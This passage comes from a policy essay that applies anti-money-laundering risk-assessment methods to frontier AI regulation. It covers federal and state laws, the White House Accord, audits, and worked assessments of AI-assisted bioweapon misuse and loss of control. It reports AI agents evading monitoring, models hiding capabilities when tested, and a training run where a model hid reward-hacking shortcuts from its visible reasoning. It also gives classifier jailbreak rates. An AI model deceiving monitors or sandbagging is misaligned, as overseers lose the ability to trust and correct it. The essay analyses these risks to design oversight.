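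Supporters want one national standard instead of fifty state ones. They also argue, in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying the rules to large research spending would spare smaller companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to overriding state safeguards and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The Institute for Law & AI called the June draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, because it wanted stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state laws. Strengthening federal powers before overriding state laws seems better, because an overridden state law immediately stops protecting people, while a new federal office needs time to hire staff and write rules.

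A separate Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The state duties remain in force until one of these proposals becomes law.

The US federal government already reviews some models before their wider release. Under an executive order of June 2026, it can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the administration to publish the framework behind these reviews. Outsiders can't judge the method because they haven't seen it, as with Singapore's early money-laundering assessment.

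### The White House Accord

The Accord describes four layers of protection. The first is internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. An independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

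Banks organize their controls in much the same way, but Danske's directors still received a softened version of the bad news. Under the Accord, the outside auditor reports to the board committee, which should help if the auditor sees everything it needs.

On December 3, 2026, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed that by December 31 each would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date.

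All of this is voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a date faces no clear penalty, and the December statement did not define the "critical areas" that the controls should cover. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore meet every deadline with weak standards and an audit that had barely started.

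The Accord could still matter because it creates expectations that a later law could make binding. According to its text, such a law may eventually make sense. Public pressure may also make the companies keep their promises. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

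### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

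Auditors must be independent and experienced, and developers must give them all the material they need, according to DLA Piper (2026). But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The June federal draft dealt with this by having the government license and oversee the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would add an annual report to Congress on whether auditors remain independent of the AI industry.

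A compliance audit only checks whether a developer followed its own framework. If that framework sets a threshold too high, the developer can pass the audit and the public will be no safer, however good the auditor is.

### The rules beside anti-money laundering

| | AML system | EU AI Act and Code | California and New York | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | National laws are binding | Act binding; Code voluntary | Binding in California; in New York from January 2027 | Voluntary |
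| Who assesses | Governments, supervisors and firms | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Developer | Developer |
| Who sets the scale | Governments and supervisors for their own ratings; firms for theirs | Developer, within the Code's rules for tiers | Developer; the law defines a catastrophe | Developer |
| Who checks | Supervisors; officials from other countries evaluate governments | The Commission's AI Office | California's attorney general; New York's financial regulator | An auditor the company hires; a committee of its board |
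| What triggers escalation | Suspicion about a customer; poor grades for a country | A risk tier or a serious incident | The developer's own threshold or a critical safety incident | No common trigger |
| What happens after a failure | Fines, orders or prosecution for firms; possible grey-listing for countries | Fines up to 3 percent of turnover; restriction or recall of a model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, perhaps $3 million for repeats in New York | No set penalty |

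The biggest difference between AML and AI rules is who assesses the risks. In AML, supervisors and governments do their own assessments, whereas in AI, officials mostly review what the developer has written. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, but it doesn't have to before release.

### Should developers choose their own limits?

The best argument for letting developers set their own limits is that nobody knows the right ones. The companies' tests are new, and a biology threshold that made sense in 2024 would have been useless once models outscored experts on written tests. A legislature could take years to replace it. Developers also know their models better than officials do, and trying different approaches may show which thresholds work.

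The Code requires companies to fix the tiers in advance. This removes some of the danger, because a company can't quietly raise its limit when it wants to release a model. It can rewrite its framework for the next model, but regulators will see the change.

The argument against this approach is that the company that profits from a release also decides how much danger the public must accept. California's approach may even encourage vague commitments, because a developer that promises to stop at a precise level of ability risks a fine if it carries on, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" risks very little. Each developer also chooses its own scale, so one may accept a risk that another would treat as an emergency, just as a "high" rating did not mean the same in Canada as in Britain.

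Separate limits for each developer also don't cap the combined risk. Suppose ten developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that their models cause a catastrophe. Each risk may sound tolerable on its own, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 percent a year and nearly 10 percent over a decade. People outside the companies bear that combined risk, and no single developer has a reason to calculate it.

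A legal limit alone would not be enough, because somebody still has to decide when a company has reached it, and at Danske the bank's own staff decided. It is more urgent to have someone outside the company decide. The AI Office is in the best position to start, since it receives the signatories' frameworks and can compare them. It could ask the developer with the loosest biological tier to justify the difference, and use its power to evaluate the model if the answer was poor.

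## Applying the method to two AI risks

If the AI Office asks a developer to justify a loose biological tier, it will have to compare ratings that companies produced in different ways. The European Code calls for "state of the art" risk modeling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that the Code does not define the term and that specialists have not agreed on what it means. An AML-style assessment is one candidate for a common method. The two assessments below concern an invented developer, and their scores and quantities are illustrative except where a source is named.

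### A biological attack with a model's help

The assessment starts by defining the scenario, because two assessors given a vague one may rate different things. The developer wants to release a new model. The risk is that within a year, somebody with no specialist laboratory experience uses it to make and release a pathogen, and the outbreak kills at least 100,000 people. This definition excludes accidents, government programs and attacks by trained virologists, which would need separate assessments.

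The assessor rates the threat 2 on the EU's scale of 1 to 4. Nobody has recorded an attack of this kind and few people want to carry one out, but a capable model could make it easier for those who do.

Without any safeguards, the model's vulnerability would be 4. The developer lists three safeguards: a classifier that blocks dangerous biology answers, bans on suspicious accounts, and screening by suppliers of orders for genetic material. Outsiders have tested only the classifier, and they got dangerous help in 10 of 40 attempts. The assessor lowers vulnerability to 3 for the classifier and gives no credit for the other two safeguards.

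Even the classifier offers only limited protection, because it failed in 25 percent of attempts and an attacker can try more than once. With ten independent attempts, an attacker has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier is therefore much better at stopping a casual user than a patient one. Account bans might work better against patient attackers, but that would need to be tested.

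The consequence score is 4 because the scenario specifies a mass-casualty outbreak. The table shows how the rating depends on the formula and on how the assessor handles consequences.

| Rule | Consequence left out | Consequence scored 2 | Severe consequence presumed (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 2.6, high | 2.3, medium | 3.0, high |
| Multiplying | 2.4, medium | 2.3, medium | 2.9, high |

In the first column, the additive score uses the EU's weights and the multiplicative score is the square root of the product. In the other two columns, the additive score weights threat, vulnerability and consequence equally, and the multiplicative score is the cube root of their product. The scenario is an attack that succeeds, so an assessor who chose a consequence score of 2 because most attempts would fail and hurt few people would count the chance of failure twice.

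When consequence is left out, the rating is high under one formula and medium under the other. Presuming severe consequences makes both formulas give "high", but it also makes that rating less informative. Under the adding rule, a risk that scores only 2 on both threat and vulnerability would then score 2.7 overall and also count as high.

How the assessor treats untested safeguards matters about as much. If the assessor had accepted the developer's claims about all three and set vulnerability at 2, the EU formula would have given 2.0, or medium.

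The finished entry would be "high, low confidence, slowly rising." Confidence is low because the best laboratory evidence concerns models from mid-2025. "Slowly rising" is based on forecasts in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 7 percent of novices with AI to complete the three central laboratory tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. AI scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so the rise could be steeper.

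### The same risk in numbers

A score of 2.6 can't tell a developer whether another safeguard is worth its price. For that, the assessor needs quantities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, who work mostly at the research group SaferAI, calculate risk as

risk = frequency of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm

Suppose people around the world make 50 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success without AI. The chance of an outbreak is then about 0.1 percent a year. If an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, that means 100 expected deaths a year. In the trial with 153 novices, the pooled estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. If the same were true of a whole attack, which is a big assumption, expected deaths would rise to 140 a year. Across the trial's range of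 0.74 to 2.62, the change would be anywhere from 26 fewer expected deaths a year to 162 more.

These figures assume that the number of attempts stays the same. If easier attacks attracted twice as many people, the total would be 280. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet link the number of attackers to the chance of success. Ferwerda and Reuter criticized money laundering assessments for much the same omission, because launderers also go where they are likely to succeed.

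Experts disagree by far more than this, which makes the choice between adding and multiplying a minor problem by comparison. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and a quarter said 1 percent or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, and the most extreme answers were even further apart.

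### How AI researchers question experts

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to quantify AI risk with experts' help in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. They first estimated the annual losses without AI, then asked experts how each quantity in the estimate would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task on a cybersecurity test. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then revised their answers separately. Finally, a computer drew many random values from each expert's ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

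Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. They covered just one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone could require 50 sets of estimates from each person. To cover every scenario, the researchers had a language model simulate five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The results suggest that the AI models of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, but the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human experts' by less than 6 percent on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. For the ransomware scenario as a whole, the human experts' estimate of the increase in losses could be more than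 ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the simulated experts gave similarly low estimates for the other eight scenarios, those results may be much too low.

Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert gave a value a third of the starting figure without AI, apparently without noticing that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they realized they might be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some were much better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

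Even so, the researchers elicited expert judgments better than most of the governments in Ferwerda and Reuter's study did. They published their method, recorded how confident the experts were and did not force them to agree. They estimated losses in dollars, so readers don't have to guess what "high" means. For their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues also tested whether one reviewer was paying attention by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. A test of one reviewer proves little, but anti-money-laundering officials could easily copy it.

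The nine volunteers may also not be typical of their field. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk, the opposite of the British mistake with cryptoassets. The estimates also describe uncertainty about average losses, so they probably understate risks in which a few rare events cause most of the damage. In the biological scenario, a rare event causes all of it. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling such events separately.

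### Checking the experts against a result

None of this shows whether the experts are right. The forecasts for the laboratory trial were too high, but they at least show which group came closest. Parry and colleagues collected them from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with AI |
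|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst although they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that skill at forecasting matters more than knowledge of the subject. A sensible panel would include both skilled forecasters and subject experts.

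Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Their median forecast for a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and their answers were much closer together. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may have moved toward the group instead of responding to the evidence.

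Answers to different hypothetical questions are also hard to reconcile. An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, questioned 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. When Parry and colleagues asked people to suppose that AI had made novices five times as successful in a real laboratory, the median rose only to 0.7 percent, although a laboratory result ought to be more alarming than a test score. The two surveys questioned different groups and described different abilities, so the answers do not strictly contradict each other. Still, a regulator that based a threshold on one of these figures could be off by a factor of two just because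 of the question's wording.

### Loss of control

In the second scenario, within a year, an AI agent that the developer uses for its own programming gets around the company's controls and acts against the company's intentions, and staff can't stop it. The assessor can treat what the model is able and inclined to do as the threat, and weaknesses in the monitoring, access limits and shutdown procedures around it as the vulnerability. Suppose outside testers have found the monitoring fairly good, so the assessor scores vulnerability at 2.

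The threat score is much harder to set. A launderer's motive is easy to guess, but nobody can be sure what a model is inclined to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for research into how often, and why, AI systems use such abilities against their developers' wishes. A model may behave well in a test because it has recognized the test. If the threat could be anything from 1 to 4, the adding rule gives a score between 1.6 and 2.8 (medium to high), and the multiplying rule gives a score between 1.4 and 2.8 (low to high). The assessor should report that range and, as FATF encourages, say that the data are too limited to support a single score.

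A model that concealed its capabilities would also make the biological assessment unreliable, since both assessments depend on tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Murray and colleagues expect the possibility of concealment to outweigh every other uncertainty once assessors include it in their calculations, because it would make all the estimates too low at once.

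A new model can also raise threat and vulnerability together. Suppose the company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a year, attempt a serious violation in one task per million, and get past the monitoring in 1 percent of those attempts, for an average of 0.1 successful violations a year. The company then switches to a more capable model, which makes twice as many attempts and gets past the same monitoring in 2 percent of them. The average is now 0.4. An assessor who updated the threat but kept last year's score for the monitoring would report 0.2. Most banks don't have this problem, because their controls don't get weaker every time they launch a new product.

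Loss of control also has no pre-AI baseline, as Murray and colleagues note, whereas an assessor can ask how likely a biological attack was before AI.

Researchers have begun to measure the conditions for loss of control. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores each model on several factors and multiplies the scores. The researchers then tested models on long simulated tasks in contained environments and found a correlation of 0.57 between the combined scores and the failures. If that is an ordinary linear correlation, the combined scores account for about a third of the variation in failures. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar capability, which suggests that inclination matters separately from ability.

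The result is promising, but the failures were simulated, and a model that can recognize a simulation might behave differently outside it. Multiplying the factors is also risky here, because if a model hides a bad inclination, the score for that factor will be close to zero and so will the total, however dangerous the other factors are. The early British ratings of cryptoassets went wrong in a similar way.

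Expert probability estimates do not settle the question either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers about existential risk from AI, broadly human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The median answer was 5 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. When AI models answered the same question, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, and most models gave loss of control as the main cause. Their agreement is weak evidence because they were trained on much of the same writing.

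The trajectory is mixed. Models are becoming more capable, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026).

### A specimen escalation rule

A rating is of little use until somebody has to act on it. The rule below is for the biological risk.

| Element | Specimen rule |
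|---|---|
| Indicator | The number of outside testers who get a complete set of dangerous instructions past the safeguards in 40 hours of trying; the regulator picks the testers |
| Level | Two or more of 20 testers |
| Action | The developer limits detailed biology help to users it has vetted |
| Decision-maker | A named risk officer at the developer applies the limit; a named official at the regulator decides whether to keep it |
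| Deadline | 24 hours for the developer, 14 days for the regulator |
| Default if evidence is missing | The limit applies if the last test is over 90 days old, was never finished or used an older model; it stays if the regulator misses its deadline |
| Exit condition | The developer passes two tests in a row, at least 30 days apart, with different testers and no warning before the second |

The indicator counts testers instead of attempts because a patient attacker needs only one success. The method names an officer because finance makes one person responsible for each type of risk, a practice AI Frontiers recommends for AI. At Danske Bank, responsibility was spread so widely that everyone could believe someone else had checked. The default matters most for a new model because it prevents a developer with no test results from using the lack of known problems as evidence that the model is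 safe.

For loss of control, the regulator could test the monitoring instead of the model's intentions. Testers might plant 100 forbidden actions among the agents' ordinary work. The company would have to stop its agents from working unsupervised if the monitoring missed more than five, or if an agent got around the controls in real use.

### Gaming the indicator

A developer that knows how the regulator measures danger can improve the measurement without reducing the danger, even by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to these shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in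 the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

The run was small and was not part of a model that Google released, but someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behavior got worse. The recent fall in cheating by other companies' models is more reassuring if the researchers measured what the models did rather than relying on what they wrote.

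Under the specimen rule, the regulator chooses the testers and keeps the second exit test a surprise, which makes gaming harder. Developers should also not train a model on the test, although they will need to fix the weaknesses that testers find. Changing the testers makes results harder to compare, since a better result may only mean that the new testers were less skilled. To check this, the regulator could have some of the old testers test the model again.

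### Too many alarms

Experience with suspicious activity reports suggests that people stop paying attention when a threshold is too low. We can check in advance whether the rule's threshold has this problem. Suppose 2 percent of testers would get through with a fairly safe model, and 10 percent with a dangerous one.

| Test | Chance of an alarm, fairly safe model | Chance of an alarm, dangerous model |
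|---|---|---|
| 1 or more of 20 testers | 33% | 88% |
| 2 or more of 20 testers | 6% | 61% |
| 4 or more of 60 testers | 3% | 86% |

With four tests a year, a level of one tester would cause at least one false alarm in about 80 percent of years, and biologists would keep losing access for no good reason. A level of two reduces that to about 22 percent, but each test would miss the dangerous model 39 percent of the time. Tripling the testers to sixty improves both figures. At 40 hours each, that is 2,400 hours, which is expensive for a university but not for a leading AI company.

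Since the limit applies automatically, nobody can ignore an alarm, but the developer can still lobby for a higher level after a few false alarms. The regulator should publish each alarm and what it turned out to mean, so that any change in the level depends on that record and not on who complains most.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The most serious objection to the specimen rule is that an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct a badly set threshold. AML authorities can correct such a mistake after a scandal.

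Engineers have dealt with part of this problem before. In its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke down a reactor disaster into smaller failures and estimated the probability of each, as Jackson and colleagues recount. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails in 1 of 100 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 1 of a million such situations. Each safeguard fails 10,000 times as often as that, so a company can learn a good deal from small failures without suffering a large one.

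That reasoning fails if one cause can defeat all three safeguards. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model can deceive every monitor at once, the risk is about 1,000 times the calculated figure, and the record of small failures may contain no warning. Jackson and colleagues add that the nuclear method assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model.

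Another answer is to pay for delay. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, a $100 million delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of an outbreak by more than 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3 percent would support the delay if it removed more than a thirtieth of that risk. One who puts the risk at 0.005 percent would reject the delay even if it removed the risk entirely. The decision therefore depends on which experts are right, and the calculation can't resolve their 200-fold disagreement.

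Some harms may not belong in such a calculation. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons outright instead of managing the risk. A ban on every model that might escape control would be hard to apply, because no test can prove that a model never will. The ban could also block many harmless and useful models.

A narrower requirement is easier to defend. For a reversible harm, a developer can release a model, watch the indicator and tighten the safeguards when it reaches the trigger level. For loss of control, the developer has to run the first test before its own agents start using the new model, because the failure could happen inside the company without any public release. If the new model fails the test or has not been tested, the agents should keep using the old model.
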